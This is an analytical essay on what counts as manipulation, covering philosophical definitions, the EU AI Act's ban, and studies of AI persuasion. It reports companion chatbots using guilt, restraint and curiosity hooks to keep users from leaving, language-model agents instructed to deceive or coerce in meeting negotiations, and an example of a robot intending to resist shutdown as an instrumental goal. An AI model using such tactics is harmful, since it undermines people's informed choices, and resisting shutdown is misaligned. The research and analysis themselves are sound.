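On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken strictly, this means that it changes behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. None of the six cases meets this definition, since each target learns something and draws a conclusion from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the strict reading excludes too much, because the victim of a guilt trip also deliberates. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as dressing smartly for a job interview.

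Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. In his view, a manipulator uses the target's reasoning but interferes with it, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The false claim clearly qualifies, and the omission may too. If Ruth is right to stay off the rock face because she lacks experience, but stays off it because she thinks most people who try it die, she has made the right choice for the wrong reason.

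It is hard to decide which reasons matter. If only the facts about what is good for Ruth count, Owen has helped her act on her reasons. But if anything she would want to consider also counts, he has kept one of her reasons from her.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". They count an influence as hidden if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions.

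The manager makes the true claim openly, and the employee can see why. With the false claim, the employee knows that the manager wants to persuade him but not that the reason is invented, and the claim works only as long as he doesn't know. The bluff also works only as long as the predator doesn't recognize it. Owen's omission is hidden too, because nothing he says suggests to Ruth that anything is missing.

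This account excludes some open tactics that many people would call manipulative. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as a form of manipulation. On their view, Owen would be manipulating Ruth if he repeated his accurate warning every evening until she gave up the climb, even though he had hidden nothing.

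Susser and colleagues also argue that manipulation undermines autonomy, the ability to govern one's own life. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy instead of inferring it from the definition of manipulation.

### Faulty mental states

On a third account, a manipulator tricks the target into a faulty state of mind. If that state is a false belief, the manipulation is deception, but it could also be undeserved guilt or too much attention to something that hardly matters. The false claim and the bluff both count as manipulation, but the true claim does not unless the manager uses it to make the employee feel guiltier than he should.

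Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator's own view or the facts determine if a state of mind is faulty. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Owen does not do this, because he thinks the missing number would have made Ruth's judgment worse. For others, who go by the facts, Owen has manipulated Ruth if she now greatly overestimates how many climbers die on the rock face, however good his intentions. But by a purely factual standard, a manager who honestly but wrongly believed that nobody else could do the task would be a manipulator too, unless the definition also required some fault in the speaker.

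### A logic of concealed influence

Leturc and Bonnet state their definition in modal logic, which adds operators such as "agent j knows that" to ordinary logic. They treat preventing an action as a form of manipulation in its own right, which they call destructive. Leaving out a term for anything else the manipulator brings about at the same time, one version is:

E^d_i (¬E_j φ ∧ ¬K_j E^d_i ¬E_j φ)

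Here i is the influencer, j is the target and φ is the outcome the influencer wants to prevent, such as the employee's refusal. E_j φ means that the target's actions lead to φ, K_j means that the target knows something, and E^d_i means that the influencer deliberately brings something about. The influencer must therefore deliberately bring it about both that the target's actions do not lead to φ and that the target does not know the influencer deliberately brought this about.

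The word "deliberately" excludes side effects. If the manager gives advance notice and doesn't think to explain why, the employee's ignorance is accidental and the manager hasn't manipulated anyone. It is manipulation if the manager withholds the reason to keep the employee from recognizing the plan. This is so even though the notice is honest, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the message is true.

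Lying has a separate formula, in which the speaker believes the opposite of the claim and hides this from the target. A manager who openly tries to talk the employee out of refusing, but lies about his colleagues, is therefore a deceiver and not a manipulator. Leturc and Bonnet's example of subliminal advertising does not fit this reading well. They consider it manipulation when an advertiser hides the technique, even though everyone knows that advertisers want to sell things. If hiding the technique is enough, the false claim, the bluff and the omission are all manipulation.

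The prey in the simulation by Bosse and colleagues is not a manipulator under the formula. It wants the predator to see certain things but does not want to keep its plan secret, and a predator without a theory of mind could not discover the plan anyway.

Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion as open pressure, but their formula contains no term for pressure. It requires only that the influencer deliberately gets the target to act deliberately and makes sure the target knows this. A friend who openly persuades someone to see a doctor could therefore satisfy the formula, as a robber does.

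| Case | Bypasses reason (strict sense) | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Concealed aim (Leturc and Bonnet's formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | No | No | No | No |
| True claim | No | No | No | No |
| False claim | No | Yes | Yes | No, but it is a lie |
| Bluff | No | Yes | Yes | No, but it is deception |
| Omission | No | Yes | Depends on whose standard applies | No |
| Unwanted warning | No | No | No | No |

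The accounts disagree most about the omission, which is also where an influencer is most likely to defend the message by pointing out that it was true.

### "The information was true, so it was not manipulation"

The defence can be set out in four steps:

1. Everything the influencer said was true.
2. True statements do not mislead.
3. An influence that does not mislead is not manipulation.
4. Therefore, the influencer did not manipulate the target.

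The second premise is false. The farmer's two empty boreholes were real, but they misled the prospector because she assumed that there were no others, an assumption he relied on but never stated.

A defender could repair the argument by requiring the influencer to tell the target every truth she would find relevant. This rules out the cases of the farmer and Owen, but the argument then depends on the third premise. Anyone who thinks that pressure can be manipulative will reject that premise, because nagging need not mislead. Framing is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. A surgeon who wanted to prevent operations could quote the death rate without withholding or misstating anything. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation.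 The surgeon has to choose one of the wordings, but that does not excuse choosing it for its effect, just as a crowded train does not excuse deliberately pushing a rival out of the door.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, rejects the defence even for speakers who believe their own conclusions. His term for what Owen does is rational manipulation, which has five conditions:

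- The persuader wants the listener to accept a conclusion.
- The persuader believes that the conclusion is true and justified.
- The persuader knows of a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
- The persuader deliberately leaves the fact out for fear that it would mislead the listener.
- The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Owen meets all five conditions. A farmer who knows that there is ore fails the second, but that hardly excuses him, since he is leading the prospector to a conclusion he knows to be false.

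Breakey argues that rational manipulation wrongs the listener in three ways. She has not consented to it, and would probably object if she knew, since people want to decide on all the evidence they consider relevant. The persuader also treats her as unable to weigh the evidence properly, and takes over a decision about her life that is hers to make. The manipulation can also backfire. If Ruth later learns of the 400 successful climbs, she may dismiss the warning entirely and stop trusting Owen. He could have avoided this by telling her the number and explaining that nearly all of those climbers were experts.

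Breakey considers three defences. The first is that people accept plenty of non-rational persuasion, such as catchy jingles, so it would be inconsistent to object to rational manipulation. He replies that someone can step back from a jingle and think the matter over, but rational manipulation has already affected the evidence she would use to do so. The second defence is that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs and can look for more information. But a listener who has no reason to suspect a gap has no reason to look, and people do not excuse lies because the victim could have checked.

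The third defence is that a true belief, or a saved life, matters more than the omission. This is the most serious defence for an influencer who wants to prevent harm. Breakey accepts that it might succeed in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, but not in ordinary life, where people do not normally think good results justify overriding someone's consent. He adds that persuaders tend to be overconfident in their judgment. Owen, for example, may be wrong about how well his sister climbs.

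Under Breakey's conditions, speakers may stress their best arguments and leave out weaker counterarguments when time is short. They may also omit facts that the listener already knows. A salesperson or a defence lawyer may present one side because everyone expects it. The listener's expectations also explain why the farmer's shallow survey differs from his selected boreholes. The farmer designed the survey to serve his own interests, but the prospector knows its limits, so it involves neither hidden influence nor a faulty belief.

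### When giving reasons is paternalistic

Owen's unwanted warning is true, complete and open, and it is not manipulation under any of the accounts in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide alone and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. It considers this too much influence, but says it does not seem to be manipulation.

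Giving a true warning may still be wrong. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of their ability to recognise or weigh reasons, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to decide. Owen's warning fits this description if he gives it because he doubts that Ruth will think about the danger properly. She may learn something useful, but she also learns what he thinks of her judgment. So even if the truth of the warning means that he did not manipulate her, he may still have treated her without respect.

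*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. Two variations on the case show how this view differs from Tsai's. Suppose Owen has complete confidence in Ruth's judgment, and ignores her request only because he has learned of a new rockfall. Tsai's conditions do not apply, because Owen does not distrust her, but he has still acted against her will. Now suppose she never asked to decide alone, and he lectures her because he thinks she is careless. Tsai's objection applies, but Owen may not have gone against anything she wanted. Ruth could reasonably be annoyed in both cases, so distrust and disregard for her wishes may be separate wrongs.

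Defenders of rational persuasion can reply that reasoning with people is a way of respecting them. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) considers reasoning with someone about moral matters an essential way of recognising their rational agency. If the same is true of practical matters, Owen would insult Ruth more by staying silent because he thought she could not follow the argument than by reasoning with her. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge. The complaint would then be about how Ruth forms her beliefs, and not directly about whether she climbs.

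These replies work best when the listener is willing to hear the reasons. In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey point out that once people understand a reason, they do not directly control how it affects their beliefs. Ruth cannot choose to be unaffected by what Owen has told her. Stevens and Casey therefore ask whether people should seek consent before arguing.

Owen can satisfy both Breakey's argument, which seems to require him to say more, and Tsai's, which seems to require him to say less. If he says nothing, he is not trying to persuade Ruth, so he does not meet the first condition for rational manipulation. He can also ask whether she wants to hear what he knows, and tell her everything if she does. He has to avoid giving her only the facts that favour staying at home. In an emergency, such as when rocks are already falling, her request to decide alone is a weak reason for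 him not to shout.

### Can a machine manipulate without intending to?

Owen's motives matter to several of these judgments, but a machine may have no motives. Suppose a photo-storage company uses a program that tries thousands of messages on customers who are about to cancel and keeps the one that retains the most customers. That message leads many customers to wrongly believe that their photos will be deleted immediately, though nobody at the company chose it for that reason.

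The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible answers for programs of this kind. Manipulation might not require intention, or it might require intention, in which case the program cannot manipulate. The program might also manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method shows the target any real reasons. The program fits his definition well because it selects messages only by how many customers stay. Blame could also fall on designers who took too little care to prevent such messages.

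Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, instead define intention so that it can apply to a machine. They note that BDI models usually take intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning, which makes them unsuitable for finding out what a trained system intends. In their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well, he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

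We can apply this to the photo company using invented numbers. The program's only goal is to keep customers. After a plain message, 50 per cent stay. After the misleading one, those customers and another 20 per cent stay, the latter because they believe they would otherwise lose their photos. The misleading message also makes people anxious, but this does not affect whether they stay.

| What happens after the plain message as well | Customers who stay after the plain message | Does the program intend it? |
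|---|---|---|
| The additional 20 per cent stay | 70% | Yes |
| They believe that they would lose their photos | 70% | Yes |
| They become anxious | 50% | No |

The program intends the false belief because the belief is a means to its goal. Ward and colleagues consider it important that the definition covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. For example, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, and intends to resist being switched off if fetching the coffee requires it.

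The definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which an observer may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version, in which the observer changes the environment and watches whether the agent changes its action. They describe a recommendation system that can keep a user watching equally well with content the user likes or with addictive content, so an observer learns little from the system's choice alone. But if addictive content did not tempt the user, a system that had been relying on temptation would have to switch. Similarly, an observer could test the photo company's program on simulated customers who know that their photos are safe. If the program then stopped sending the misleading message, that would be evidence that the customers' false belief was among its reasons for sending it.

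The two versions agree only if the agent always finds the best action after such a change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains from it. A program that has finished learning and sends the same message to everyone will not react, whatever the observer guarantees. To see a reaction, an observer would have to rerun the process that selected the message, because that process responds to what works. The prey with three fixed reflexes raises the same problem, since any adjustment to the predator's rules happened through evolution, not in the individual animal.

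Even a reliable test of intention would miss some harmful messages. If the false belief about photos were a by-product that kept nobody from cancelling, the program would not intend it, but customers would be just as misinformed. An influence-centred approach avoids this gap because it depends only on how the message affects the person. A message that damages a customer's reasoning is manipulative on this approach, whether a person or a program produced it and whatever either intended. By contrast, Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account influencer-centred because it requires someone to influence the target intentionally.

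The influence-centred approach is easier to apply to machines, because researchers can study the customers without determining what goes on inside the program. However, it cannot distinguish manipulation from accident, since an outdated sign that keeps walkers off a safe path also gives them a false belief. This distinction may not matter much for protecting people, because both the walkers and the customers need correct information, but it matters more for deciding whom to blame.

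### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

European law combines the two approaches. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems whether they aim to distort someone's behaviour or only have that effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions as the European Commission's guidelines interpret them. The prohibition applies only when all of these conditions are met.

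| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The ban applies to the companies that provide systems and to those that deploy them |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | These include exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses, even if the person notices but cannot resist |
| The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour | They appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made |
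| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and may fall on someone else |
| A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm | The guidelines discuss this separately, as a further condition |

The wording covers getting someone not to act, because deciding not to act is a decision. The guidelines support this reading indirectly. Their definition of "material distortion" is much like the one in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which a consumer's decision expressly includes a decision to refrain from acting. Suppose an insurer's chatbot falsely tells a patient that an operation usually fails, and she cancels it and becomes seriously ill. The chatbot has used deception to change her decision, and the harm comes from not having the operation.

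Selective disclosure is a less certain case. If the chatbot listed the real complications but left out the high success rate, everything it said would be accurate. The guidelines suggest that a system may appeal to emotions if it is transparent and accurate. This chatbot would hardly be transparent, so the insurer could not safely rely on the truth defence.

The ban can apply even if the provider did not intend harm. According to Freshfields, the guidelines count a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence, alter or control behaviour, or objectively aims to. The guidelines make exceptions for incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions, and for misleading answers that a generative system produces by mistake if the company has warned users about such errors.

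The ban in the Act's original proposal covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability. Cohen (2023) applied Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation to the proposal and found it poorly designed for the threat from manipulative AI. The final Act added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour even if that is not their objective.

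The requirement of significant harm still excludes much of what philosophers would call manipulation. If an AI assistant gave Ruth the same selective warning as Owen, and the warning kept her off a rock face that really was too hard for her, the ban would not apply. Breakey would still object, because a good outcome does not remove the wrong. The photo company's program might also fall outside the ban if customers lost only a small monthly fee, although the EU's Digital Services Act separately forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users.

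The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Article means. The Act's general exceptions also apply. DLA Piper (2025) gives national security as an example, so the ban might not cover a system that an intelligence agency used to stop an adversary from acting.

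## What AI systems have been shown to do

The importance of a ban on manipulative AI depends on whether AI systems can change what people decide. To do this in the way Bosse and colleagues describe, a system must be able to identify what its target believes and wants, and to work out which information would change the target's decision. The experimental game MindGames can test the second ability alone or together with the first.

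### The MindGames task

Moore and colleagues built the game to measure planning theory of mind. A persuader and a target exchange typed messages about three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. The target doesn't know four of them and initially prefers C.

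To get the target to choose A, the persuader has to disclose two particular facts of the four the target is missing and withhold the other two. The target stays with C if it learns nothing new, and chooses B if it learns all four. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the target likes all three things and counts each rise as +1, each fall as −1, and anything it doesn't know as 0.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Its choice |
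|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the first experiment, the target is a program that always picks the proposal that scores highest on the information it has. If there is a tie, it keeps the one it preferred earlier. Rhetoric has no effect on its choice. The target is naive, meaning that it doesn't account for what the persuader left out. It answers questions about its information and preferences truthfully, but volunteers nothing.

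A persuader who disclosed facts at random would win at most 7.5 per cent of games, but Moore and colleagues used 10 per cent as the chance level in this experiment. They ran the game in two versions. In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the bot knows and values, so one well-chosen message is enough to win. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask the bot for this information.

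### From o1-preview to o3

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, first ran the game with 124 people and several language models. They focused on OpenAI's o1-preview, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In 2026 they repeated the experiment with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and compared it with the same group of people. Each success rate comes from about 200 games.

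| Persuader | Bot's mind hidden | Bot's mind revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | Not above the 10% baseline | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

People's success rate fell from 29 to 22 per cent when they could see the bot's mind, but this drop could be due to chance. Seeing it made a very large difference to both models. Results also varied widely among people, as some never persuaded the bot in up to five attempts and others succeeded every time.

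The messages suggest that o3 went wrong by asking too little and disclosing too much. In hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the bot knew or valued and disclosed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, which is a poor strategy when two of the facts the bot lacks would ruin the result if disclosed. In one game, o3 sent three messages praising proposal A for faster development and greater public trust, both of which the bot disliked, before it asked about the bot's preferences.

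Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind. In their view, it can match a list of preferences to a list of facts, which is enough when the other agent's mental states are given, but it does not build a causal model of that agent's mind when it has to ask about them. They concede that the scores fit other explanations. o3 may have had trouble planning several steps ahead or tracking who knew what. It may have acted as if its partner would be more cooperative, because it learned from human conversations in which people volunteer relevant information. The language model that sorted messages into questions and disclosures may also have misclassified some.

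On any of these explanations, o3 was good at calculating which facts would change the bot's choice but bad at gathering the information it needed for the calculation. The prey in the simulation by Bosse and colleagues does not have to gather information, because it starts with the predator's rules. An AI system with a detailed record of its user's preferences and past decisions would be in a similar position, and o3 did about three times as well as people when it was given the information it needed. However, o3 dates from April 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so its score of 6 per cent is no guide to how current models would do.

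### Stopping a choice is easier than directing it

The persuader in MindGames scores only if the target chooses A. Just stopping the target from choosing C would be far easier. The game is designed so that a fully informed target abandons C, which means a persuader with that goal could tell the bot all nine facts and succeed every time, without asking questions or using theory of mind.

Disclosing only some of the missing facts would often work too. In the invented game above, the persuader can disclose any of 16 combinations of the four missing facts. Nine combinations move the bot off C, but only one makes A its sole favourite. A persuader who made six disclosures, each chosen at random from the nine facts with repeats allowed, would move the bot off C about 59 per cent of the time and make A its sole favourite 7.5 per cent of the time.

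The published scores therefore understate how well the same persuaders could have prevented a choice. A game in which o3 talked the bot out of C and into B counted as a failure. If the goal had been to stop C, o3's habit of disclosing too much would have been an advantage. This is the same asymmetry between preventing and inducing a choice, but here it doesn't depend on any assumption that messages are independent.

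It depends on the truth being unfavourable to C. An influencer like the farmer whose surveys show ore has to choose what to disclose, and so faces the difficulty that o3 failed to overcome in the hidden games.

### People as targets

In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues used people instead of a bot as the targets. In the first, with 152 participants, the researchers told the targets what to value and paid them a dollar for each game in which they chose the best proposal by those values. In the second, with 79 participants, the targets followed their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. In this version, persuaders could also try to change what the target cared about.

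| Targets' preferences | Target's mind | People as persuaders | o3 as persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Hidden | 34% of 44 games | 51% of 43 games |
| Assigned | Revealed | 35% of 62 games | 66% of 35 games |
| Their own | Hidden | 37% of 57 games | 43% of 23 games |
| Their own | Revealed | 54% of 48 games | 94% of 18 games |

o3 did better than people in all four comparisons, but only the two with the mind revealed are statistically significant. The clearest result in the hidden games is that o3 beat chance comfortably against people, having failed to do so against the bot.

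These figures exclude unfinished games and any game in which the target's first choice, made before the persuader had sent a message, did not fit the target's preferences. Moore and colleagues kept 184 of 413 games in the first experiment and 146 of 422 in the second. In the second, the rule about first choices removed three quarters of o3's finished games and about half of those with human persuaders. No persuader could have affected a choice made before the conversation began, so the rule doesn't directly favour either side. But it means the 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games, 17 of them successes. o3's lead in that comparison remained significant when the researchers put the excluded games back.

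o3 asked people far fewer questions than it had asked the bot, but it still disclosed a lot. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, it asked only 0.4 questions per game, compared with 4.7 against the bot, and disclosed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen after the same disclosures. o3 would have persuaded it in 2 per cent of those games, and so would the human persuaders.

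People's helpfulness explains part of the difference. They mention what they want without being asked, and when two proposals are equally good for them, they may choose the one the other person is hoping for, whereas the bot keeps its first preference. Even so, human targets in the role-playing experiment almost never did worse by their assigned values than the bot would have, and in 19 per cent of games they did better. Rhetoric probably mattered too. In one transcript, o3 seems to have tried to change the target's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

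Moore and colleagues take this as evidence that a system can persuade people without a planning theory of mind. A system's success in changing people's minds is therefore weak evidence that it understood them.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, GPT-5, in open conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. GPT-5 argued against the claim if the person leaned towards it, and for it otherwise. Some participants supplied a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a stressful job, so in some cases GPT-5 tried to talk people out of something they were inclined to do.

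On average, GPT-5 shifted people's ratings further than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, but people fell into two very different groups. Of 84 people whose ratings the researchers compared step by step, 44 ended about 4 points from where they began. The other 40 moved about 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. If an influencer speaks well before the target has to act, part of the effect may therefore be gone by then. The researchers measured only agreement, not later actions. GPT-5 could also succeed with arguments that would suit almost anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether it can plan around a particular person's beliefs.

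### Robots that act before a mistake

The persuaders in MindGames pursue their own preferences, but robotics researchers have used the same kind of reasoning to protect the person whose mind the machine is modelling.

*Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (Zapata, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a wheeled robot programmed to keep people from tripping. In the scenario, a person is about to cross a room to a couch, and a ball they cannot see is in the way.

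1. For each object in the person's field of view, it supposes that the person intends to walk there. It plans a route using only the objects the person can see, then simulates the walk in the room as it really is. If the simulated person hits something, the robot marks the intention as dangerous.
2. It simulates the walk again with itself standing next to one object, then another. If the person would now see the robot and take a safe route, the robot makes that move.

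The robot has no speaker and does not move the ball. It drives up to the ball, and the person sees a large machine ahead and walks round it. In BDI terms, the person still intends to reach the couch and loses only the belief that the direct path is clear. The robot predicts the person's route by using its own route-planning software as a model of the person. This is simulation in Cuzzolin's sense, and it suits the task because people and robots both steer round obstacles they can see.

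In 167 usable computer simulations, the robot detected every real danger. It also raised false alarms in a fifth of the runs, and these made up roughly four in ten of its alarms. That is tolerable when a false alarm only makes a robot move across the room unnecessarily. The robot found a response in only 85 per cent of the cases where it detected a collision, taking about three quarters of a second to do so.

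Zapata and colleagues then tried the robot on people. Six volunteers used a joystick to steer a simulated person, with a view that hid the ball, and all six went round the ball once the robot appeared. Five others walked across a real room while reading a sheet of paper, with a backpack in their path. The robot moved next to the backpack each time, and all five reached their chair safely, though some were rather startled. The trials show that the system can run fast enough to be useful. They are weak evidence that it prevents falls, because nobody made the same walk without the robot, and the researchers had told the walkers to ignore the backpack, so the walkers presumably knew it was there.

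Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot that can speak, to correct false beliefs that would spoil someone's plan. In their main example, Alice puts a bowl in a cabinet and leaves the kitchen, and Bob moves it to a second cabinet. When Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup, the robot infers that she is making soup, will need the bowl and will look for it in the wrong place. It then tells her where the bowl is.

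Telling the robot to remove disagreements between its beliefs and Alice's was not enough to produce this behavior, because that goal also allowed an unhelpful plan. The robot could tell Alice that the bowl was not in the first cabinet and then move it somewhere new. Alice would no longer have a false belief about which plan would work, but she would not know where to find the bowl. Shvo and colleagues therefore also required that at least one plan work and that Alice believe it would. This left the robot two solutions. It could tell her where the bowl was, or it could put the bowl back where she expected it, which would make her belief true without her ever learning that it had been false.

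The researchers staged parts of the videos. In one, they paused the recording to put a phone charger in the robot's hand, and in another they closed a door that the robot appeared to close. The robot's reasoning was automatic, but it would have needed better hands to carry out all these plans unaided.

*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) describes planning software that anticipates when a person won't know what a robot has done. For example, if the two are cooking pasta together and the robot adds salt while the person is in another room, the person may add more. An earlier version of the software assumed that everyone learned of every action. The new version considers the choices the person might make and tracks what they would have seen in each case. It adds a message only where a difference in beliefs would harm the shared task, because a robot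 that reports everything is a nuisance. This is a form of selective disclosure, but the robot chooses what to disclose based on what the person needs to know for their shared goal.

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated homes to test robots against a stricter standard for when to speak. The robot has to stay silent even when it knows that someone has a false belief, and help only once the belief gets in the person's way. If David thinks the apple is on the table but it is in the fridge, the robot waits until he fails to find it. This avoids needless interruptions, but it means the robot does not prevent the mistake. The researchers' own system reached a task accuracy of 14 per cent, and general-purpose models that worked directly from the images stayed below 4 per cent.

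### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more the longer their customers stay. A customer who types "I'm going to head off now" has said they intend to leave, so the app does not have to infer this. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how such apps respond to goodbyes. In three sets of chatbot conversations, the share containing a goodbye ranged from 12 to 23 per cent, and long conversations were more likely to contain one.

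The researchers tested six popular apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the customer, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. Two coders judged 200 final replies from each app.

| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the customer was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer, hinting at something the customer would miss, and describing the chatbot physically holding the customer back. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of them, so companion chatbots evidently don't have to use these tactics. The replies alone don't show whether the other companies wanted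 this behaviour or their models picked it up in training.

De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot to measure the effect on people. They asked 1,161 adults to talk to it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
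|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Curiosity hook: it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure: it complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Guilt: it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Participants also rated how they had felt, and curiosity accounted for much of the hook's effect. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies, often to object or to correct the chatbot. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, and neither did guilt, even for the reply that begged the user to stay. Many people replied out of politeness, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

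The reply comes when the person already intends to leave, so it can only delay the action. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply, and in 75 per cent of them the person said again that they were leaving. The intention remained, as the employee's does when the manager clears the agenda without changing the employee's mind. The curiosity hook worked best because it gave people a new desire that they could satisfy only by staying. It delayed them by less than a minute and a half on average, but an app with millions of customers could gain a lot of time by using it at every goodbye.

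A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the curiosity hook with a neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook was just as effective after 5 minutes, so it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The restraint and guilt replies scored 74 and 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for the hook. People recognised the hook as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but apparently didn't mind enough to leave. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the restraint and guilt replies, but little reason to drop the hook, which is the most effective tactic.

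The test of the apps shows what commercial chatbots wrote to simulated customers, and the experiments show how paid volunteers reacted to a chatbot they had just met. Neither shows how customers with a long attachment to a companion would react. They might respond more strongly to guilt, or they might have learned to ignore it.

### AI assistants negotiating a meeting

When AI assistants handle people's correspondence, one assistant may try to influence another. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate a meeting time for their users. One model in each pair acted as the influencer. The researchers told it to negotiate fairly in the baseline runs. In the other runs, they told it to get its preferred time by persuasion, deception or coercion, which meant threatening the other agent with penalties and imposing them. The influencer scored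 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an undesirable slot or no agreement.

When the agent negotiated fairly, it won its preferred slot in under 3 per cent of runs. All three kinds of influence raised that figure sharply but also caused negotiations to break down. Compared with a compromise, which is worth 0.5, each win gains half a point and each breakdown loses half a point, so counting wins and breakdowns gives a rough estimate of the net gain.

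| Instruction to the influencer | Won its preferred slot | No agreement | Rough net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.01 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.04 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.28 |

The estimate for deception matches the gain of about 0.28 that Smith and colleagues measured. They also found that persuasion made almost no difference overall. Its losses came mainly from runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, which tended to offer a compromise. The influencer rejected the compromise, insisted on its first choice and got nothing. The coercion runs were limited to 8 turns and the others to 12, so some breakdowns may be negotiations that ran out of time.

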